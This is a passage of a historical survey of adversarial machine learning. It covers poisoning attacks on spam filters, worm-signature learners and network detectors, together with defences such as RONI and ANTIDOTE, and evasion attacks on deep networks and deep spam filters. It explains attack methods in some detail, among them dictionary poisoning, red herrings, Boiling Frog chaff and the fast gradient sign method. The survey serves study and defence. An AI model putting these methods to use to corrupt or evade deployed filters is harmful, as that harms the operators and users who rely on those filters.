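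The labels were approximate. For Yelp, Shrestha and colleagues counted users as fraudulent if the site's own filter had rejected at least one of their reviews. For Amazon, they counted anyone who had written a four- or five-star review that most voters found unhelpful, which must include some honest people whose reviews were badly written. Mislabelled users would make fraud look less effective than it is.

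The number of ratings per person probably matters more. In the Yelp hotel data, 5,027 users had given only 5,857 ratings, so most had rated a single hotel. If an account has only one rating, a collaborative filter has no other ratings to compare with Alice's. The simulated attackers gave their fake users long, carefully chosen rating histories. Most of the suspected spammers cannot have done so, and were more likely trying to change a business's visible star rating and persuade people who read the reviews.

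*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review, and got the money back from the seller. The products' ratings and sales rose during the recruiting and fell after it stopped, when more one-star reviews arrived. Because these reviewers were real people who bought the products, they were more expensive than the software-generated users in the experiments and harder to detect.

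The laboratory work therefore predicted the fraud's general aim and its reliance on false accounts or opinions, but not its usual method. There is good evidence that sellers buy ratings on a large scale, but little public evidence that they design profiles to fool a collaborative filter. Companies seldom publish details of attacks on their own systems, so some may have gone unreported.

### Fake-review rules and streaming fraud

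Governments have treated fake users and ratings mainly as consumer fraud. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written reviews of experiences nobody had. It also bans the sale of fake followers and views when the buyer uses them to misrepresent influence for a commercial purpose. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. It also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones.

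The authorities have also acted against sellers who misuse genuine reviews. In 2023 the FTC accused The Bountiful Company, which makes food supplements, of getting Amazon to list new products as variations of established ones. The new products then displayed the ratings, reviews and "best seller" badges that the old ones had earned. The company agreed to pay $600,000. This method required no fake customers, because the false information was about how the products were related.

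On music services, fraudsters can earn money directly from fake plays. The services usually pay rights holders from a common pool according to their share of plays, so each fake play takes a little money from other musicians. Fake plays can also influence charts and recommendations, but a fraudster can profit even if no real person hears the song.

In September 2024 US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million this way. In a 2017 calculation quoted in the indictment, Smith expected 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, to produce 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent each, those would bring in about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. According to the prosecutors, he spread the plays across hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs so that none would have a suspicious number. Smith's accounts risked detection for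 playing too few songs too many times, whereas Lam and Riedl's fake users stood out because each rated too many films.

Such music has since become far more common. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reports that it receives almost 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, over half of all uploads on the busiest days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent. It now labels the tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. That limits how many real listeners they reach, but fraudsters who generate their own plays do not need recommendations, so Deezer also has to detect the fake plays.

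## Corrupting the training data of filters and intrusion detectors, 2004 to 2018

Like recommenders, spam filters and intrusion detectors learn from data that outsiders can supply. Theorists began studying deliberately corrupted training examples in 1985, long before anyone tried such an attack on a spam filter.

### How much corruption a learner can survive

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can reach a target error rate ε only if β, the corrupted share of its training examples, satisfies β < ε / (1 + ε). A filter that must be 90% accurate therefore needs fewer than one bad example in eleven. The attacker they assume knows the true rule and the current state of the learning algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and can supply any example.

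The proof describes two situations that call for different rules but produce the same training data. Here is a version with invented numbers. At one company, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate. At another, invoices are spam (all of them fraudulent) and newsletters are welcome. At both companies the disputed kind makes up 10% of real spam and 10% of real ham. After an attacker has added some false examples, both companies have this training data:

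| Label | Undisputed messages | Newsletters | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Ham | 90 | 10 | 10 |

The attacker supplied the invoices labelled as spam and the newsletters labelled as ham at the first company, and the other two groups at the second. One example in eleven is false in each case, and the learner cannot distinguish the two companies. A filter fitted to the wrong company misclassifies 10% of the real spam and 10% of the real ham. Collecting more data does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

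Random mistakes do far less harm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy despite randomly flipped labels, as long as the rate of flipping stays clearly below one half.

Kearns and Li also showed that if β is below ε/4, or 2.5% for a target error of 10%, a learner can succeed by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing, however. Learners trained on examples of only one class tolerate much less corruption. For example, a learner might choose a rule of the form "flag anything that has all of these features" from n yes/no features. If it is trained only on examples to be flagged, it can tolerate a corruption rate of less than ε/(n − 1), which is 0.1% for 101 features and a 10% error.

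### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

Between 2002 and 2006, people in the spam-filter business argued about whether "Bayesian poisoning" worked. They used the term both for padding spam with innocent words, which is evasion, and for teaching a filter to treat innocent words as signs of spam, which is poisoning in the sense used here.

Graham-Cumming reviewed the dispute in 2006 and noticed that vendors' opinions matched the kind of filter they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said that the tricks had "little (if any) success". Paul Graham, who had written a Bayesian filter, had also dismissed them. Graham-Cumming was not neutral either, since he had written POPFile, but in 2004 he had published a successful attack on it.

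The best early evidence on false positives came from a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, which Graham-Cumming summarises. They added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, so the share that were legitimate roughly doubled. In another, the spam share fell from 94% to 84%. They suggested ignoring common words, or treating as neutral any word an outsider could guess.

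Graham-Cumming's next attack aimed to weaken the evidence against every spam word at once. A Bayesian filter may estimate how typical a word is of spam by dividing the number of spam messages that contain it by the total number of spam messages. If "pills" appears in 400 of 4,000 spam messages, the result is 10%, but another 36,000 spam messages without the word reduce it to 1%. Each attack message therefore contained only a random eight-letter string, such as HLAHEJGE, under a header copied from real spam, which made the filter recognise the message as spam and train on it.

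He tested this on 10,075 of his own messages, of which 3,417 were spam. The filter originally caught 99.80% of the spam. With 100 one-word messages added for every spam message, or 341,700 in all, it caught just under 97%. The attack needed almost 3,400 extra messages for each of the 101 spam messages it got through, and it slightly improved the filter's treatment of legitimate mail. An operator could also stop it by deleting rarely seen words from the filter's database, or by not training automatically on every message. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

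Five months later he helped describe an attack that took much less effort. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a spam message that POPFile had caught and added the word "one" a thousand times. In that user's mail, "one" was only slightly more typical of ham than of spam, with probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464, so each appearance multiplied the odds in favour of ham by 1.15. But POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so a thousand of them multiplied the odds by about 10 to the power of 62, and the message got through.

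The user would then click "spam" to correct the mistake, which would do further damage by adding 1,000 to the spam count for "one". To show the effect, Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end" a thousand times each, and corrected POPFile after each one got through. The filter then blocked a short, friendly email that contained all three words. They had chosen the words to match that email, although a spammer who sent hundreds of messages might hit on them by chance. The user had labelled every message correctly, as the program's makers recommended.

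POPFile could have prevented this by limiting how often it counted a word in one message. SpamBayes already counted each word only once per message, so repeating a word in a message would not raise its count. An attacker would have to send many different words instead.

### A dictionary sent to SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested that approach. They chose SpamBayes because it relied entirely on learning and had more than 700,000 downloads. In their scenario, an organisation filters everyone's mail with one copy of the program and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail received. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers. The organisation always correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam.

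Correct labels are enough for the attack to work. Apart from a small adjustment for rare words, SpamBayes scores a word as

share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of ham containing it)

A score near 0 suggests ham and a score near 1 suggests spam. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and then receives 101 spam messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The table uses invented counts to show the effect on two words.

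| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1,000 | 200, then 301 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| subcommittee | 10 | 1, then 102 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The score for "meeting" hardly changes, because the filter has seen the word so often. "Subcommittee" goes from strong evidence of ham to strong evidence of spam. Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2008 study, explain that this ruins the whole filter because the attack changes the scores of nearly all rare words. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but several rare words probably will.

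Nelson and colleagues also showed why an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should send as many words as possible. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a word to an attack message does not weaken the effect of the others. The extra word can only raise the expected spam score of the next legitimate email or leave it unchanged.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 messages based on the email of Enron, the failed energy company. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussions, which did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter.

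The attack was much less subtle than the 1% figure makes it sound. At 204 messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the clean mail combined, and the dictionary messages contained 7 times as many. Nelson and colleagues argued that people notice the number of messages more than their length. That may be true of users, but an operator could easily set a limit on length. Nelson and colleagues anticipated such checks and said attackers could adapt to them, but did not test how well a shorter attack would evade them.

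### Blocking one particular message

An attacker who wants to stop one email needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing rival bids. The contractor sends the customer spam naming the competing companies, their products and their employees. After the filter trains on this spam, a real bid that mentions those names looks like spam to the filter. The rest of the customer's mail arrives as usual, so the customer has little reason to suspect the filter.

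To test this focused attack, they picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and used a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker who could guess only some of the words in each target. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and about half the words guessed, it misclassified 32%. Partial guesses work because the guessed words become much stronger signs of spam, while the scores of the other words fall only slightly.

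### Rejecting harmful training messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures how much harm each new message would do before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing mail as a small training set, and another 50 as a test set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
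3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets right.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, and discard the new message if it does too much damage on average.

In a trial with seven versions of the dictionary attack and 120 ordinary spam messages, RONI identified every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Adding any one of the attack messages to the training data reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, whereas adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. To succeed, the dictionary attack had to make the filter misclassify mail in general, so its effect was bound to show up in a random sample of mail.

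RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. These messages were meant to block an email that had not arrived yet, so it could not be in the test set, and they did little harm to the messages that were. RONI's success against dictionary attacks also came from a small preliminary trial. The trial did not cover attacks that send shorter lists of words in more messages, which might stay below the cut-off.

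The other defence adjusted the filter's thresholds instead of its training data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so spam may still score higher than ham even when both are above the old threshold. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. SpamBayes then never labelled ham as spam, even under attack, and labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure. But it labelled almost all the spam unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox, so users would have had to sort through the spam themselves.

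### Misleading worm samples

Security researchers had encountered the problem of correctly labelled but misleading examples two years earlier, in work on worms. A worm is a program that exploits software flaws to copy itself from one computer to another. Defenders can stop a worm by blocking traffic that matches its signature, a set of byte strings found in every copy. Worms spread too fast for people to write signatures by hand, so researchers built systems to learn signatures from captured samples.

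Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), attacked one such system, Polygraph. One of its learning methods built a signature from every string that all the captured samples shared, and blocked only traffic containing all of them. This works well if the attacker ignores the defence, but an attacker who knows about it can add useless strings, which Newsome and colleagues call red herrings, to every copy of the worm. These strings become part of the signature. The attacker then drops one from later copies, which no longer match. When the system captures a new copy and corrects the signature, the attacker drops another.

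Newsome and colleagues built a version of the attack around a real exploit for a web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, so they could fit in 400 two-byte red herrings without making the worm longer. They simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, with the learning system monitoring 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. They assumed that every new signature reached all the computers instantly, which favours the defence.

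Under these assumptions, the worm infects about a thousandth of the remaining vulnerable computers for each sample the system captures. The number infected after s samples is therefore about

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999ˢ)

Polygraph needs five samples of an ordinary worm that varies its appearance to produce a correct signature, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 computers. If the worm has 400 red herrings and drops them one by one, Polygraph needs 400 samples, and the worm infects about 330,000 computers.

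The worm has to detect when a new signature is in use to drop its red herrings at the right time. A simpler version includes each red herring in each copy with probability p. After s samples, about 400 × pˢ of the red herrings will have appeared in every sample, and a new copy gets through unless it contains all of those. With p = 0.995 and 100 samples, the signature contains about 242 red herrings, and 70% of new copies get through. With p = 0.999, the simulated worm infected 305,000 computers. Hamsa, a rival system, missed only 5% of copies in the case where Polygraph missed 70%, because it stopped adding strings to a signature once the signature matched little enough innocent traffic.

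Kearns and Li's bound does not cover these attacks, because it concerns false examples and assumes that the system will be tested on the same kind of data as its clean training examples. All the worm samples were genuine, and the worm's author could change the worm after the system had learned from them.

Polygraph also had a naive Bayes learner, which resisted red herrings because it set its threshold from innocent traffic. Newsome and colleagues beat it with a correlated outlier attack. Suppose 5% of innocent requests contain the same ten strings, and the attacker puts a random three of the ten in each copy of the worm. Each string appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of innocent traffic, a ratio of 6. The learner multiplies these ratios, so an innocent request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A copy of the worm scores only 6³ = 216 from its three strings, multiplied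 by the ratio for the code it needs to work. If that code appears in one innocent request in 100,000, the worm scores 21.6 million, less than the innocent request. No threshold can then block the worm without also blocking those 5% of innocent requests, and capturing more samples does not help.

The same attack might work on spam filters. Newsome and colleagues suggested that spammers could add phrases from job offers to their spam, which could make a filter block real offers or make users reluctant to report the spam. For worms, they recommended running the vulnerable program on captured samples to see which bytes actually trigger the flaw. This should exclude red herrings, which don't trigger it. All of this was laboratory work, since nobody had yet deployed such signature learners widely.

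### Gradual poisoning of a network detector

Unlike spam filters and worm-signature learners, some intrusion detectors train without labelled examples. They learn what normal traffic looks like and report anything unusual, so an attacker can try to change what counts as normal.

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for large networks that used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in data. They used traffic records from Abilene, an American research network, where four patterns described most normal traffic. The detector subtracted these patterns from the current traffic on each link and raised an alarm if too much was left over. Every week it retrained on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged.

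The attacker in their study plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. During the training week, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The best practical method was to add chaff only when traffic was above a set level, such as its average, and to add more the further traffic rose above that level. This makes traffic on the route more variable. PCA finds the directions in which data vary most, so one of its patterns shifts towards that route. When the flood arrives, the detector subtracts most of it as normal variation.

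Huang and colleagues report that the detector missed 3.67% of floods before poisoning and 28% after one week in which chaff increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%. Unlike the SpamBayes attacker, who had to change thousands of words slightly, this attacker could make a large change to a few of the 54 measurements the detector used.

A sudden rise in traffic might set off an alarm, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a slower method, named Boiling Frog after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. The attacker starts with a little chaff and increases it every week, by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% in the experiments. Each week's detector accepts most of the new chaff because the previous week's chaff now counts as normal traffic. With growth of 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks longer to have this effect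 but was harder to notice.

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaced the variance with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. It is the median of the readings' distances from the middle reading. For the traffic readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker pushes the last reading up to 100, the variance jumps to about 1,254, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE also used a new alarm threshold that allowed for occasional large deviations in normal traffic. It performed about as well as the original detector on clean data and far better on poisoned data.

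A simpler kind of detector keeps a running average of normal data and flags anything too far from it. An attacker can shift the average towards a planned attack by repeatedly sending inputs that the detector only just accepts. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* calculates how far the attacker can move it. Poisoning works well if the attacker is unrestricted, but becomes very hard if the operator limits, for example, the attacker's share of the traffic.

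### A single crafted example

The earlier attackers added words, strings or traffic according to a simple plan. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used calculus to design the most harmful training example they could. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The examples nearest the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine its position, so one badly placed example can move it.

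The attack starts with a real example from one class and gives it the label of the other. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Train the classifier on the clean data plus the false example.
2. Calculate which small change to the false example would most increase the classifier's errors on a separate set of data.
3. Make that change, and stop when further changes no longer help.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained classifiers to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, using 100 images for each pair. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image without the further changes raised it much less. The changes also made visual sense. For instance, the bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter, more like a real 1.

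A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), reports the same single-image figures and explains that they were the best of five attempts from different starting images. Without the repeated attempts, an attacker needed to control 4% to 6% of the training data to reach an error rate of 15% to 20%. That is still far worse than the damage that Kearns and Li's theory shows to be unavoidable. With 5% of the examples corrupted, their bound rules out a guaranteed error rate below about 5.3%, but leaves open whether a better learner could come close to that rate.

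The attacker in these experiments also had access to the training data and could choose the false example's label, advantages that a spammer would lack. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that a spam filter gets its labels from its users, so a spammer can send any message but can't make users label it legitimate.

### False reports to Gmail

That obstacle is smaller at a free email service, where spammers can open accounts and label messages themselves. Huang and colleagues had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2011. They found it hard to believe that users of a small organisation's filter would mislabel mail on purpose, but said many users of web-based email might be malicious.

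Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", trying to train Gmail's filter to let similar ones through. Bursztein, who worked on preventing abuse at Google, counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

This is much better evidence of real poisoning than any laboratory test, because it comes from people with access to the filter's own data. But it shows only that spammers tried. Bursztein gives no figures for how many false reports they made or how much extra spam got through. Gmail also combined a large linear classifier and a deep network with sender reputation and other methods that Google kept secret, so it did not depend on a single learned filter.

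Bursztein recommends three defences against such campaigns. Operators should limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or network addresses. Before releasing a retrained classifier, they should run it and the old one on the same traffic and look for unexpected differences. They should also keep a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly. Like RONI, this last check should reveal broad damage but is unlikely to reveal an attack on one particular email that nobody thought to include.

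## The same weakness in deep networks, from 2013

Most of the filters in the early evasion experiments were linear classifiers, which add up weights. By the early 2010s some researchers thought nonlinear classifiers, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, would be much harder to evade. A 2013 test by Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this. They built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of the files past it.

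Biggio and Roli explain that this result was misleading because Šrndić and Laskov's strategy suited linear classifiers. Its failure showed little about how the detector would withstand an attack designed for it. Two groups published such attacks before the end of the year.

### Malicious PDFs and invisible changes to pictures

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented at a conference in September 2013, examined how easily an attacker could get malicious PDF files past a learned detector. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing content from a PDF can break it, but adding content is easy, so the researchers allowed the attacker only to increase the counts.

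They set the detectors to block 0.5% of legitimate files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The attack usually added the same keyword, "/Linearized", over and over, because it had the largest weight in favour of classifying a file as legitimate. This is a good word attack on a program that counts repeats, like the message that got past POPFile by repeating "one" a thousand times.

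In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported a similar weakness in image recognition. They wanted to understand what deep networks learn, not to study security, so they looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

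One of the networks was AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. Szegedy and colleagues got it to label a variety of pictures "ostrich" by slightly changing their pixels, and they found a change that worked for every picture they tried. The average change to a pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

Random changes did far less harm. On handwritten digits, a carefully chosen change of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

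### How a gradient guides the attacker

Both groups used the gradient of the classifier's score, which is a list of how fast the score changes as each feature increases. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, so a spammer who knows the weights already has it. In a nonlinear classifier, the gradient changes with the input.

In an invented example, a detector scores each file as 5 − 2ab, where a and b are the counts of two harmless keywords, and blocks files that score above 0. A malicious file has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 5. Increasing a has no effect while b is zero, but increasing b to 1 lowers the score to 3, and increasing it to 2 lowers the score to 1. The gradient is now −4 for a and −2 for b, so the attacker should switch to a, which no fixed ranking of the two keywords would have indicated. Increasing a to 2 lowers the score to −3, and the file gets through.

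Biggio and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure:

1. Calculate the gradient for the current version of the file.
2. Make the permitted change that lowers the score fastest.
3. If the file now differs too much from the original, return to the closest version within the limit.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

The attacker keeps modifying the file after it has passed, because the operator could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that only just passes.

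Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could not see inside the detector. This attacker had only 100 sample files, labelled by the detector, and used them to train a substitute. Attacks designed on the substitute worked almost as well on the real detector.

Neural networks at first seemed much safer than support vector machines in these tests, for a reason that later misled many designers of defences. The network converted its total h into a probability g = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), so its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when h is 0 but only about 0.000045 when h is 10. When the probability that a file is malicious is almost 1, small changes to the file hardly affect it, and the search stops because the gradient is too small to guide it. Biggio and colleagues restarted the search by also rewarding changes that made the file resemble legitimate ones, and the network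 then turned out not to be hard to fool.

### Many small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that changes too small to see have such a large effect because deep networks are too linear. Many researchers at the time blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity instead.

Suppose an attacker can change each of n features by at most ε. To raise a linear score as much as possible, the attacker increases every feature with a positive weight by ε and decreases every feature with a negative weight by ε. To lower the score, the attacker does the reverse. Either way, the score moves by

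ε × (the sum of the absolute weights) = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight. The change to each feature stays small however many features there are, but the total effect grows with n.

The table compares the pills advertisement from the naive Bayes example with two pictures, using invented weights. The advertisement's spam score had to fall by 6, and the target for the pictures is the same drop.

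| Input | Features changed | Change in each | Average absolute weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills advertisement | 3 words | 1 | 2.33 | 7 |
| Digit, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 30 |

The spammer makes three large changes, because a word is either in the message or not. The attacker changes 150,528 numbers in the photograph, each by 1% of its range, and the effects add up in the same way.

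Random noise is much weaker because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the weights are about the same size, noise typically changes the score by ε × m × √n, which for the photograph is about 0.08 instead of 30. The average weight may be smaller in a classifier with more features, which would reduce both figures, but the chosen change would still be 388 times as effective as the noise.

For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues treated the score as if it were linear close to the original picture. They then needed to calculate the gradient only once:

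altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient of the network's loss)

The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel, so every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. They called this the fast gradient sign method. With ε at 0.007, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image network, gave to a photograph.

The attack also worked on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. At the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

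The formula is exact for linear classifiers, which Szegedy and colleagues had already found to misclassify digits after changes about as small as those that fooled networks. For deep networks it is only an approximation, though a good one. Later attacks that took many small steps and recalculated the gradient at each one were stronger, which would not have happened if the networks were perfectly linear. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) still describes the linear account as a hypothesis.

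### 2004 or 2014?

Biggio and Roli's complaint about the 2014 starting date is partly about credit. They write that deep-learning researchers were "re-discovering well-known phenomena". For example, those researchers presented as new both the use of substitute classifiers and attacks that repeatedly follow the gradient while staying within a limit, although Biggio's group had used both in 2013. A workshop on the subject had already taken place in 2007, and an annual one on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

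Both authors had a stake in this, since much of the neglected work was their own. Claims of priority for the earlier work can also go too far. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) calls the PDF attack the first to show that learning algorithms are vulnerable to evasion by optimisation, but Dalvi and colleagues had already treated the spammer's choice of words as an optimisation problem in 2004, although only for naive Bayes.

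Biggio and Roli are right about when the field began, as the spam experiments of 2004 and 2005 show. But "re-discovering" describes the later methods better than it describes what Szegedy and colleagues found.

People can see the padding in a spam message, but they could not see what had been changed in the pictures the networks labelled "ostrich". Image recognition also had no obvious adversary. Spam filters fail partly because spammers study them, but these networks scored well on ordinary test pictures and then failed on nearly identical ones. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the networks had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village. Spam research had not prepared people for the idea that a network could score well on tests without learning those concepts.

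Szegedy and colleagues also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled another, an effect researchers call transfer. They split 60,000 digit images into halves and trained networks A and B, with different layer sizes, on one half. They trained network C, with the same layer sizes as A, on the other half. The table shows how many errors each network made on test images altered to fool A.

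| Alteration | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Biggio and colleagues had also relied on transfer when they used substitute detectors, but between classifiers of the same type. Here it worked between different designs and between networks with no training images in common. The table also shows that the smallest possible change that fools A often fails on C, because it only just fools A. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) likewise found that minimal changes transferred relatively poorly between deep networks trained on ImageNet photographs. An attacker who cannot test the target therefore has good reason to make changes larger than the minimum.

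### Real attackers can make large changes

After 2014 most research on defences assumed an attacker who is given a picture and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) called such problems "abstract, toy games".

They asked what real attackers have to preserve. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must evade software that detects copies, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border as long as they can see the fight. Someone who writes malware needs it to keep working and doesn't care what it looks like. Like the other two, a spammer doesn't have to stay within 1% of an original and can write any message that still sells the product.

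Gilmer and colleagues specifically excluded earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism. Dalvi and colleagues had a practical reason for limiting the number of words a spammer could change, since every change might make the message less effective.

In security, the idea of a "small" change may not make sense. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of a program's instruction to write a file. An attacker can make a brown pixel slightly darker but can't slightly change "write", and changing it to "read" may stop the malware from working. They think this difficulty is one reason most researchers chose to attack image classifiers, even though malware detection has far more real adversaries.

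The objection is strongest against claims that a defence makes a product secure. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a system that fails the small-change test is vulnerable if anybody has a reason to attack it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a system is secure. The test is also easier to repeat and score than many spam and malware experiments.

### Deep spam filters under attack

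The best evidence for a direct comparison with the experiments of 2004 and 2005 comes from deep networks that also filter spam. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six of them on public email collections. The LSTM processes a message in order and stores information about earlier words. The attention model adds a layer that gives some words more influence. The dense network connects every input to every unit, the CNN detects short runs of words, and the transformer compares all the words with one another. DistilBERT is a small transformer that its developers had already trained on a large amount of general text.

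To choose which words to attack, the researchers queried an LSTM filter with each word on its own and recorded how strongly the word suggested spam. They then altered the most spam-like words in spam and the least spam-like words in ham. The table shows each filter's accuracy on the Enron collection with 3% of the words selected.

| Filter | No attack | Words made unrecognisable | Words deleted | Extra letters inserted | Synonyms |
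|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 64.4% | 96.3% |
| Dense | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 96.8% |
| CNN | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 97.1% |
| Attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 79.9% | 97.4% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 96.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 93.8% |

About half the messages were spam, so 55% is little better than guessing. Inserting letters is the old "V1agra" trick, and it worked for much the same reason. The LSTM's accuracy fell the most, as expected, because an LSTM had chosen the words, but the same words also made the other filters less accurate. When the researchers chose words by a different method, making them unrecognisable reduced the LSTM's accuracy only to 86.7%.

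Replacing words with synonyms would have suited a spammer best, because it keeps the message readable. It had little effect, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym. Deleting the most spam-like words worked better against the filters, but it might also remove the spammer's sales pitch.

The attack most like a good word attack added one legitimate sentence to each spam message. The LSTM's accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points, the transformer's by 0.9 and the dense network's by 7.2. Since this attack changed only the spam, the dense network's drop means that roughly one in seven spam messages got past it as a result. However, adding one sentence is a mild attack compared with adding most of Lowd and Meek's word lists.

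Hotoğlu and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, to write 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. DistilBERT classified 71% correctly, and the other five filters 32% to 46%, which is worse than guessing. This is only weak evidence that AI can disguise spam, as Paul Graham had expected, because the filters also got much of the new legitimate mail wrong. They had learned from old email at one energy company, Enron, and may simply have picked up patterns particular to that collection, as Meyer suspected of Wittel and Wu's filters in 2004.

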